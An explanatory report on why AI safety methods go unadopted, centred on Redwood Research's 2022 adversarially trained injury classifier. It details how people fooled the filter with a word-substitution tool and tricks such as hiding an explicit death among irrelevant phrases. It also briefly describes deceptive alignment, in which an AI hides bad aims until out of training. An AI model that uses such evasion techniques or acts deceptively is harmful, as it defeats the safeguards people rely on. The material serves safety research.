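# Safety research projects with real experiments that AI developers did not adopt

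## What does it mean for a safety project to go unadopted?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. In much of this research, researchers propose a method, build it, run experiments to measure how well it works and publish the results. They usually hope the method will be used by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

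Many methods are never adopted, and bad work is only sometimes the reason. A project can have data, code, a peer-reviewed paper and competent staff and still change nothing about the systems people use. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a project that had all of these, an attempt to train a text filter that would almost never miss a description of someone getting hurt. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, gave it a full episode, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). There is no public sign that any frontier developer used the filter, though Anthropic put a broadly similar one around its own models three years later.

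### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which a developer picks to give the model a particular skill or manner. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on polite refusals to explain how to make a bomb.

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, here usually "harmful" or "not harmful". It typically produces a score, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold the developer picks. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks.

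These two rates have different denominators, so equal rates can produce very different numbers of errors. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier misjudges 1% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will miss about one harmful request and block about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests will be harmless. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body through which several leading developers cooperate on safety, treats this trade-off as unsolved because systems that catch nearly all harmful requests tend to refuse harmless questions and slow the product down.

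Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that developers did adopt. People compare two of a model's answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model, by trial and error, towards answers that the second one scores highly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed RLHF for safety, but it also made models much more helpful. A language model trained without RLHF or a similar method just continues the text it is given, instead of responding to what the person asked for. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed RLHF among the common ways of shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training.

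### Where adoption can happen

An AI developer has adopted a method if it uses the method, or something derived from it, to train, test, monitor or deploy AI systems that people use. Citation alone does not count. For example, Delaney and colleagues cite Redwood's 2022 paper as a proposal for making models more robust, but readers cannot tell from that citation whether any company trains its models that way.

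A developer most clearly adopts a safety method by using it in production, either training its public model with it, as with RLHF, or running it alongside the model, as with a classifier that screens requests. A developer can also use a method in testing before release. This may matter even if the method doesn't change the model, because a bad result can delay a launch or require the developer to add a safeguard.

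Research can also have effects short of adoption in this sense. Other researchers may reuse a project's code, data or findings, or the project may lead people to take up or drop a line of work. Neither effect puts anything into a product, though either can be a step toward one. A clear negative result can also save other teams a year of work.

Safety projects do influence research priorities, but it is very hard to credit a change to any one project. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of published safety papers over time. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of those papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. *Whose Safety?* attributes the shift to the spread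 of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and defend. Individual experiments may also have contributed, but a count of topics cannot separate their effect from that of ChatGPT.

### Four outcomes that look alike from outside

When a method is missing from current practice, at least four different things may have happened:

- The method failed its own test. Redwood's filter did not reach the near-perfect reliability that its builders were after.
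- The method worked and the developer left it on the shelf. OpenAI built a watermark for text, a hidden statistical pattern that marks writing as machine-made, and did not release it.
- Something simpler did the job. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, beat a far more elaborate tool of theirs at spotting harmful requests.
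- Developers may yet use it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can see the flaws in each case; Delaney and colleagues thought it too early in its development to help with the systems of 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum still had it under research directions a year later.

It makes sense to stop work on a method that failed, but one that worked and went unused may need only a law that requires it, a customer who asks for it, or a cheaper version.

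These categories overlap, though. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. The Forum lists this among promising research directions, yet in the same passage describes it as a baseline defence. Whether a project counts as adopted also depends on how narrowly one defines its method. Nobody took up Redwood's particular classifier for injuries in fiction, but developers do use several separately trained filters that their builders harden against attack. A narrow enough definition will make almost any research project look like a failure, so each assessment should also consider whether developers use a closely related method.

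### The cost of using a method

The usual explanation for why a working safety method goes unused is the alignment tax, which is the money, speed or capability a developer gives up by using it. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this research is discussed, describes the two extremes. With no tax, the safe system is as good as the unsafe one, so there is no reason to build the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness. Real methods fall in between, and the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between persuading companies and governments to accept the tax and doing technical work to reduce it.

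Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to a model without the safety work. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and other expenses put into the method. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay from steps that must happen one after another, such as collecting prompts and then demonstrations.

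Developers choosing a classifier have to trade off setup time, running costs, and maintenance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quickest kind to set up is an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful, but running a second model on every request is expensive and slow. A custom-trained classifier takes longer to build and usually costs less to run. A linear probe is cheaper still because it uses calculations the main model already performs. But developers generally have to retrain a probe for every new model version, and it may miss harmful material unlike its training examples.

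Adoption depends on more than money and speed. In October 2021, while the injury project was under way, Redwood's staff took questions from the public in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). One questioner asked them to imagine that by 2035 Redwood had built tools that made models much safer with almost no loss of performance, but the richest laboratories still did not use them, and to explain why. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, offered a simple model in which a laboratory uses a sufficiently reliable safety technique if the pressure on it to do so is greater than the inconvenience. That pressure comes from the laboratory's leaders and employees, among others.

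His list of inconveniences is useful because it applies even to techniques with no performance tax. A method might require unfamiliar software. His deliberately silly example was having to write the training code in Haskell, a programming language that few machine-learning tools support. A method might also have many components, or depend on work that the organisation is bad at or dislikes. He had the impression that machine-learning researchers find human labellers annoying to deal with and so underuse methods that need them. A method might also need an independent team of attackers whose objections the company takes seriously.

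Shlegeris then sorted the possible failures by how inconvenient the technique would be to adopt. The laboratory might not care, which would have surprised him, since he thought people could persuade almost any existing laboratory to do fairly easy things. It might care somewhat but find the technique too much trouble. Or the technique might be so uncompetitive that even heavy pressure would not get the laboratory to use it. Redwood was aiming at the middle case by testing techniques on a small scale, so that a laboratory could later adopt them with the practical problems already solved. Shlegeris guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk from AI accidents lay in situations where researchers had more or less solved the problem but the relevant laboratories did not use the solution.

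The model is useful as a checklist but weak as a theory, because nobody can measure pressure or inconvenience, and after the fact one can always say that one of them was larger. RLHF also fits the model a little awkwardly, since companies adopted it even though it needs a great deal of human labelling, the kind of work Shlegeris expected researchers to avoid. Delaney and colleagues consider reputation, regulation and usefulness as incentives, and conclude that the largest benefit of techniques like RLHF is that they make the model a more useful product. That benefit in effect outweighed the inconvenience. A method that only prevents rare disasters offers nothing comparable, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer techniques whose benefits are quick and fairly certain.

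### What the public record can and cannot show

Outsiders learn about adoption mainly from documents that companies choose to publish. A system card, usually published when a model is released, describes that model's tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which tests and protections a company will require as its models become more dangerous. Some companies also publish papers on systems in production. Occasionally, the people who built a deployed system say which earlier work they drew on, and this is the best evidence. Most of this information comes from interested parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks sources from for-profit AI companies with an asterisk in its reference list, including the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

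Occasionally an outsider can tell that a safety method wasn't adopted by looking at the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 21 production systems in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Fifteen of them ask the user for approval before certain actions. None uses trust labelling, which marks each input by how far the system should trust it, although academics had written eight papers about it. Evidence of non-adoption is rarely clearer than this, but outsiders can't check for a training method in the same way, because it isn't visible on the screen like an approval prompt.

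The Frontier Model Forum's report is the closest thing to an industry-wide inventory. It establishes that RLHF and fine-tuning on examples of refusal are common practice, that Google, Meta and Anthropic have each built custom-trained classifiers, and that unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a finished model, is still exploratory. But the report covers both methods that member companies use and methods they are only researching, and it usually doesn't attribute a method to a company, so a method's inclusion doesn't prove that it is in use. The report also doesn't claim to be exhaustive, so a method's omission is little evidence that companies don't use it.

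Counting papers is also a weak test of adoption, mainly because companies can publish research without using it. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output) and 10 about robustness. The companies could have published all 19 interpretability papers without using interpretability in any product. The search also missed some research. It found no papers on safety in interactions between several AI systems, although DeepMind had published relevant work, which fell outside the search because of the papers' titles or their first authors' employers.

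The count also leaves out research the companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research private. A result can help a competitor or a foreign government, and writing a paper takes time. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because describing a defence can help people trying to break it. Redwood's filter was robustness research, so a lack of company papers building on it is weaker evidence that no such work happened than it would be in other areas.

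Documentation is incomplete even on matters that companies have promised to report. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reports that when OpenAI opened a web page for its safety test results in 2025, it called the contents a "snapshot" of its efforts. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, though The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that the companies may have run tests privately. Outside evaluators do not fully make up for the missing documentation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for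 independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports, and Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish.

The more likely a company would be to disclose that it uses a method, the more its silence suggests that it doesn't. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company uses some technique, and a 50% chance that it would keep quiet if it did. Finding no mention of the technique then lowers the probability of use only to one third. The same silence would be much stronger evidence for a technique that the company would be proud to announce. The strongest evidence that a method went unused comes from people in a position to know, either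 in a postmortem where a project's authors explain what went wrong or in a developer's public account of why it decided against a release.

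## What did Redwood Research's injury classifier project build and measure?

Redwood Research tried to build a system that would continue a story and, as far as anyone could tell, never add an injury to it. Project lead Daniel Ziegler (2022) thought this would have been the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-formalise kind of catastrophe so reliably, but he wrote in his postmortem, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that the project fell short of this goal.

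The project's peer-reviewed paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), describes the system and its tests, and links to the adversarial data, the story generator and the trained classifiers.

The team used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. They wanted a failure that people without special training could recognise and that a fairly small model could mostly detect, so that they could push reliability to levels machine-learning researchers seldom study. They also wanted one that no computer program could define. Ziegler told Filan that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to call it a huge number of times, which would be impossible if a person had to judge each case.

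### The high-stakes setting

Most work on making models behave well aims at good average performance, which is reasonable when no single mistake does much damage. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes reliability setting as one with both a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assume that some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any example during training, but that running it on every output after training would take too much work. For example, people might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions.

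A developer in this setting starts with a baseline system that does its job well but occasionally fails badly, and has a limited number of careful checks to remove those failures without making the system worse at its job. The average-performance measure matters because a filter could prevent every catastrophe by blocking everything. Ziegler described this measure to Filan as a way to quantify the alignment tax.

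Ziegler, following Paul Christiano, divides the problem of making advanced AI safe into two parts. The first is oversight, because people may be unable to tell whether an AI system's action was good. The second is high stakes, because one rare mistake in deployment can be irreversible, even after perfect oversight in training. The injury project worked only on rare mistakes and assumed that people could already judge the outputs.

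Nobody can show that a system will never fail, so the team measured reliability in two ways. They estimated how often injuries got past the filter on ordinary story text and measured how hard it was for people to deliberately make the filter fail. Ziegler told Filan that these loosely match two ways a future AI system with hidden bad aims might misbehave. It might do so at random, so rarely that training would probably never reveal it, or it might wait for a clear sign that it had left training.

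### A story generator with a filter

The system received a prompt of three sentences from a story and had to write the next sentence, called the completion. Ziegler and colleagues call the prompt and completion together a snippet. A completion counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

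The sentences came from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team fine-tuned it on fan fiction from a 300-gigabyte archive, but ended up using only a small part, taken in alphabetical order of file name, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were heavily overrepresented. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts their number at 4,300. Ziegler conceded to Filan that this skew may have narrowed the range of injuries in the test. It may also have made the generator a worse writer, which would have made its quality easier to preserve.

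The filter was a much smaller model, DeBERTa V3 Large, with 304 million parameters. The team fine-tuned it as a classifier on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled injurious, not injurious or "Unsure". Injuries are rare in random story text, so the team used rules of thumb to find more. One rule was to pick snippets with the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and no mention of food such as bread. About 10% of the training snippets were injurious, and the team repeated each of these up to five times so that the classifier would learn more from them. They also treated "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier more cautious.

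Training the classifiers took little computing. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each of their four classifiers, with each version taking 12 hours on a single GPU, and kept the version of each that missed the fewest injuries at a comparable strictness. Labelling took more effort and involved more than 100 people, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

The system used rejection sampling. The generator proposed a completion, and the classifier scored how likely it was to be injurious. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the completion and drew another. After 100 rejections, it output nothing.

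To choose the threshold, the team showed contractors pairs of unfiltered completions to the same prompt and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win for each. The team could then simulate any threshold by checking how often the completions that passed it had won. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. They picked the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

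The thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system discarded any completion with an injury score above about 0.2%. In a new comparison on 5,000 prompts, the filtered completions scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, which confirmed that quality had not dropped.

The filter was very strict. It rejected about a quarter of random snippets, and between 50% and 60% of the completions proposed during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because violent prompts need many more draws. Suppose the classifier accepts every completion for nine peaceful prompts, but only one in ten for a battle scene. If the system draws one completion per prompt, the classifier rejects about 9% of them. If the system keeps drawing until each prompt has an accepted completion, it needs about 19 draws, and the classifier rejects 9 of them, or 47%.

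According to Redwood's figures, the generator had to write at least two sentences for each one it delivered. The quality score doesn't include this extra computation.

Readers hardly noticed the strict threshold because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that this made the task easier than one with a narrow target, such as winning a game of Go, and guessed that such a strict threshold would hurt performance more there. The paper leaves open whether the result would hold for text generation in general.

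### Three rounds of attack

The team then looked for adversarial examples, meaning any injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, and trained the classifier on them. The term is broader here than in research on image classifiers, where attackers mostly make tiny changes to a picture, because Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked.

For the first round, Ziegler and colleagues built a web page where contractors wrote a prompt and a completion and saw the classifier's score. Contractors could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training snippets, of which labellers judged 46% to contain an injury.

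In the second round, the team used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the examples people had written. For each original, they kept five to ten paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and had people label the resulting 12,514 snippets. Only 21% were injurious, but checking a snippet takes much less time than inventing one.

The third round used the project's main invention, an editing tool for attackers. A contractor started with a snippet that already described an injury and had to lower its classifier score while keeping the injury. When the contractor clicked on a word or a gap between words, the tool listed plausible replacements or insertions from a separate language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

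The tool also highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's output. It chose them by saliency, a measure of how much the score would respond to a small change in the numbers the classifier uses to represent each word. The third round yielded 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious.

In one recorded attack, the original completion had a narrator who expected to search through a hundred bodies in a building. The classifier, already trained on the first round's examples, scored it at 0.67. Over about 20 minutes, many suggested substitutions and a few manual edits made the text stranger at every step but kept the bodies in it. The final version had the narrator "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze, and the classifier scored it at 0.0034.

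People did this work because an automatic attack must check that the altered text still describes an injury, and a program that could check this reliably would itself be a better classifier. The team still tried to train a language model as an attacker, rewarding it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often produced harmless text that one classifier wrongly blocked, and its output became repetitive.

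The team compared four classifiers to see what each round of adversarial data contributed. They trained the baseline only on ordinary story snippets, then added one more round for each successive classifier. They removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, which kept all four training sets at 166,210 snippets, so any difference would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

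### Results on ordinary stories

The main test used 100,033 new snippets, which the team drew without searching for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The labels marked 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%, as injurious. Ziegler and colleagues report these results:

| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Estimated injury rate after filtering | Quality (50% = no loss) |
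|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only (baseline) | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 49.3% |
| + manual examples | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 49.6% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 49.4% |

The baseline classifier did as well as the others without training on any adversarial examples. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold, and adversarial training made no measurable difference. In the conference version, Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability to strict thresholds. They also compared the classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1, including some loose enough to let many more injuries through, and the adversarially trained ones did not perform noticeably differently from the baseline.

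The nine misses in the table come from four snippets. All four classifiers missed a line about remembering a past life, which technically implied that somebody had died. The first three also missed a reference to a dead character called Alex, the only one of the four snippets that the researchers considered clearly injurious. The last classifier caught that reference but missed a remark that a man had not looked so good when last seen, though he might only have been drunk. The classifier trained on manual examples also missed a suggestion that someone would have to stay for a couple of nights.

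### How two misses become 0.003%

An earlier version of the paper led with a fall in injurious completions from about 2.4% to 0.003%, a more striking result that the published abstract omits. The 2.4% is the share of injurious snippets in the test set, so it is the rate for the generator with no filter. The 0.003% is an estimate for the baseline classifier, based on two missed snippets.

Two misses out of 2,447 injuries is a false negative rate of about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. But someone who uses the filtered generator wants to know what share of the snippets that reach them contain an injury. The baseline rejected 25.5% of the test set's 97,586 harmless snippets and accepted about 72,700. With two misses, that share is about 0.0028%, already close to the published figure.

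The remaining difference comes from a correction for rejection sampling. As Ziegler explained to Filan, a violent prompt may need 20 draws before the classifier accepts a completion, and each draw is another chance for it to miss an injury. A test with one completion per prompt therefore gives such prompts too little weight. The team could have labelled fresh filtered output from each classifier, but that would have taken four times as many labels, and the team had already collected the test set when they noticed the problem.

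Instead, the researchers reweighted the labels they had. For each relevant prompt, they generated 100 completions, recorded the share *p* that the classifier accepted, and gave the snippet a weight of 1/*p*. The weight is 1 if the classifier accepts every completion and 20 if it accepts one in 20. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets.

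The weights of the accepted snippets should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, because a prompt that passes despite a low chance of acceptance gets a correspondingly high weight. An estimate of 0.0030% therefore means that the baseline's two misses had a combined weight of about 3. The final classifier also missed two, but their combined weight was about 2.2, so its estimate is lower.

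The apparent improvement from 0.0030% to 0.0022% reflects which two snippets each classifier missed. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0 to 0.0070% for the baseline and from 0 to 0.0056% for the final classifier, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that these are probably too narrow. Weights can be as high as 100, and one more missed injury with that weight would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%, more than 30 times the published figure.

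### Why very rare failures are so hard to measure

If one classifier misses two snippets and another misses three, the difference is too small to show which is better. Five misses cannot be split more evenly between two classifiers, and counts this small vary a lot by chance. Two observed misses are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses in a test set of this size.

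The comparison between the baseline and the final classifier is even less informative. Each had two misses, one of which they shared. If adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the team would have needed about 50 misses from the worse classifier to have a good chance of detecting the improvement with separate random samples. That would have required a test set around 25 times larger.

Even a perfect score on this test could not have demonstrated the near-perfect reliability that Redwood wanted. If a classifier makes no errors in *n* random trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. With some 73,000 accepted snippets, zero misses would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.004%, and the baseline's estimated rate was already lower than that.

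The factor of 3 comes from the chance of seeing no failures in a sample. If a system fails with probability *p* on each output, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* independent outputs, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean sample of one million outputs is weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, because a system with exactly that rate would produce such a sample 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is lower takes about 3 million labelled samples with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one failure turns up.

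A sample of 3 million snippets would be about 30 times the size of Redwood's test set, and labelling errors would become a problem long before anyone finished labelling it. Redwood's two labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 snippets, or 0.39%, which is about 130 times the failure rate the team was trying to estimate. At the same rate, the larger sample would produce nearly 12,000 disagreements to resolve in a search for perhaps three real failures. Ziegler and colleagues list better ways of measuring reliability among the directions for future work, because random sampling takes so much labelling when a classifier is very robust.

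### How much harder the classifiers were to break

Attackers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. The measurable effect of adversarial training also appeared in these deliberate attacks. The team had contractors attack all four final classifiers with the editing tool over 14 days of work. Each day, the team assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one it was. Other people then checked that the submitted snippets were injurious.

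Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find an adversarial example for the baseline classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% interval 31 to 67). This was about a 2.2-fold increase, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold.

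The final classifier also stopped most of the attacks that contractors had designed against the earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. But a contractor with no special tools could still get an injury past the best classifier in under an hour.

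These attacks had to meet a stricter standard than those in the training data. During training, contractors could submit any snippet that scored below 0.05. In the final test, a snippet had to score below the real threshold of around 0.002, although the team rescaled the display so that contractors still saw 0.05 as the target. The looser standard had let the team collect more training data, with some risk that it would not resemble the failures that mattered.

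The same measurements showed that an earlier version of the paper had overstated how much the editing tool helped. That version described an informal trial in which one contractor produced an adversarial example every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. It reported this as a tenfold difference, although the slower figure depended on a single success. In the later head-to-head test, the speed-up was about 1.5 times for the baseline classifier and 1.7 times for the final one.

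One researcher also rated ten successful attacks on each classifier for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The ratings tended to be lower for classifiers with more adversarial training. The worst example against the baseline mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died, by having him smile at her in the afterlife.

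Part of this decline may reflect how the contractors worked. They tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the stronger classifiers. The test labels had no "Unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so many doubtful snippets counted as injuries. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors also tended to reuse a handful of strategies.

Ziegler and colleagues describe a different result from another attacker, one of the researchers, who got an unmistakable death past the filter after about an hour with the same tool. The text began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and then turned to advice about camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

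## Why did the injury classifier fall short, and was that foreseeable?

Redwood Research first presented its injury classifier as a success and corrected that impression about four months later. In May 2022, it released the paper with a blog post describing the work as progress against deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while secretly pursuing other aims. By September, Ziegler was writing that the project had produced neither a robust classifier nor good evidence that the method doesn't work.

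### How Redwood scaled back its claims

The May post reported an estimated failure rate of 0.003% for the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, but some readers missed that the figure was for the baseline. One congratulated the team on cutting failures by three orders of magnitude. Another asked whether the project had worked at all, since adversarial training had only doubled the time attackers needed. This reader had hoped for a defence that nobody could beat without special tools.

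A team member replied that they had also hoped for better results, and guessed that someone without the editing tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier. Contractors without the tool later took 44 minutes on average to find a failure, though these were mostly borderline cases.

Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt discussed the reaction years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris recalled that a lot of people complained, and that the most helpful criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder.

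The paper's claims became more modest too. In the conference abstract, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that adversarial training had tripled the time attackers needed when working without the tool. In the last version, they wrote that it had doubled the time, which is much closer to their best estimate.

Ziegler published the postmortem, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, on 17 September 2022. He wrote that the filter still let injuries through on randomly sampled stories, that adversarial training had not made this rarer, and that some blatant injuries got past the filter. He said the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Redwood added a note to the May post.

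Ziegler thought Redwood's own poor choices in training might explain the outcome, so he didn't claim the project had shown that adversarial training can't produce very high reliability. To show that, a team would have to do the training well and still fail. He concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness on a hard task while making lots of mistakes.

Oliver Habryka, who had given feedback on the postmortem, later reviewed it and praised Redwood for admitting the overstatement. He considered the classifier a reasonable project and thought Redwood had not made a similar error since.

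### What the follow-up tests found

After publishing the paper, the team checked how much the classifier had learned from the rewrites, the attacks that contractors made with the editing tool. They tested it on validation rewrites, which they had held back from training, and set the cut-off at a predicted injury probability of 0.5 instead of the filter's much stricter threshold. Ziegler reported that the classifier labelled more than 99% of the validation rewrites harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the training rewrites injurious.

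The paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives lower figures, with injuries in 62% of the training rewrites and 67% of the validation rewrites. The two sources may have counted "Unsure" labels differently, but neither explains the gap. Even on the lower figures, about 1,000 of the 1,513 validation rewrites contained an injury, and the classifier can have correctly flagged at most 15 of them at the 0.5 cut-off.

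The final classifier still blocked most attacks designed against its predecessors, but it seems not to have learned that these texts described injuries. The texts had all started with low scores, and training seems to have raised many of those scores slightly. That was enough to trigger the filter, which rejects anything that scores above about 0.002.

Ziegler said the classifier fell short because the team had used small models, which couldn't learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. This is plausible, but a result on validation examples can't show whether the classifier failed to learn its training examples or learned them without generalising. A larger model might help with either problem, while more varied attacks would mainly help with generalisation.

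The team found another blatant failure. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, took about 40 minutes with the editing tool to write a passage in which a man in a peaceful garden suddenly and explicitly dies, followed by a string of irrelevant phrases about boats and spying. The classifier scored the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

The passage shows that the classifier could miss a death that no human reader would miss, but not that Redwood's story generator would ever produce such a sentence, because Thomas wrote the completion as well as the prompt. Ziegler also took it as tentative evidence that the tool was good, because Thomas had gone through the irrelevant phrases several times, replacing many words with the tool's best suggestions. This would have been far more laborious by hand. Ziegler guessed that the tool sped up the search for blatant failures by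 much more than it had sped up the contractors, but the team didn't measure this or test the tool's features separately.

### Did contractors look for the wrong failures?

Ziegler's postmortem discusses what it might take to achieve robustness in a section he labelled "informed speculation", starting with the attacks. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. An easy way to do that is to make the injury vaguer. In one typical submission, a character who has just slit someone's throat remarks that another character made it look easy the day before, which only implies an earlier victim. Ziegler didn't blame the contractors, who were following instructions, and thought Redwood should have rewarded them for finding the most blatant injuries.

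Part of this explanation has good evidence behind it. Ziegler and colleagues report that researchers on the team used the same tool with different strategies and found more direct injuries than the contractors did. The tool could therefore produce severe examples, and the contractors' incentives or methods must have limited what they found.

It's less clear that training on severe examples would have fixed the problem. A classifier might learn to catch the deaths in its training data but miss a new one hidden among irrelevant phrases. One of Redwood's questions for its next project was whether a model has to train on the worst failures, or whether training on weaker attacks can protect it from stronger ones.

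### Did the team retrain too rarely?

The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were attacking it with the editing tool, so they collected about 6,400 rewrites, including the validation set, against just two versions. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and kept using it. Ziegler thought the team should have collected many small batches and retrained after each one. The classifier might then have quickly learned to resist a trick, and contractors would have had to look for other weaknesses.

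This is a sensible criticism of the data collection, because a classifier learns less from a thousand uses of one trick than from a thousand different tricks. But the team never compared frequent retraining with the method it used. A classifier can also go through many rounds of training and still be easy to break if contractors can easily find a new trick each time. Ziegler also wanted to know whether fewer batches of more varied examples, which would be cheaper, would work just as well.

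### Did the classifier learn to recognise attacks instead of injuries?

Text that people have altered to fool a classifier often looks strange. Redwood's classifier could have learned to flag strange text without getting better at recognising injuries, and Ziegler suspected this explained much of its apparent improvement. If so, the classifier would catch more attacks of the kind it had trained on but be no better at catching plainly described injuries.

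The training data made this shortcut available. People labelled 62% of the training rewrites injurious, compared with 10% of the ordinary training snippets, so recognising a rewrite would have helped the classifier predict the label. The shortcut was imperfect because the other 38% of rewrites were harmless text in much the same style. But with a threshold of about 0.2%, even a slight rise in the score due to strange wording could be enough to block an attack. This would also explain why the final classifier blocked so many rewrites while scoring nearly all of them as probably harmless.

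Other evidence is mixed. The time contractors needed also roughly doubled when they worked without the editing tool, so the classifier can't have been relying only on recognising the substitutions the tool tended to suggest. But its training data also included attacks that people had written by hand, and it may have learned to recognise those too. The lack of improvement on ordinary stories fits Ziegler's suspicion but supports it only very weakly, because the baseline missed just two injuries there, so there was almost nothing to improve.

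A direct test would run the classifier on new harmless passages that people had rewritten in the style of an attack, and on new plain-prose descriptions of injuries that the baseline missed. A classifier that had learned to spot attacks would block many of the harmless passages and still miss the injuries. Redwood didn't report such a test.

Ziegler again proposed more rounds of training. Once the classifier blocked anything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, and the classifier would have to learn about injuries. He expected the same problem to persist up to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. If the available attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to resist only those attacks and remain vulnerable to others.

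### Was the task testing ability instead of alignment?

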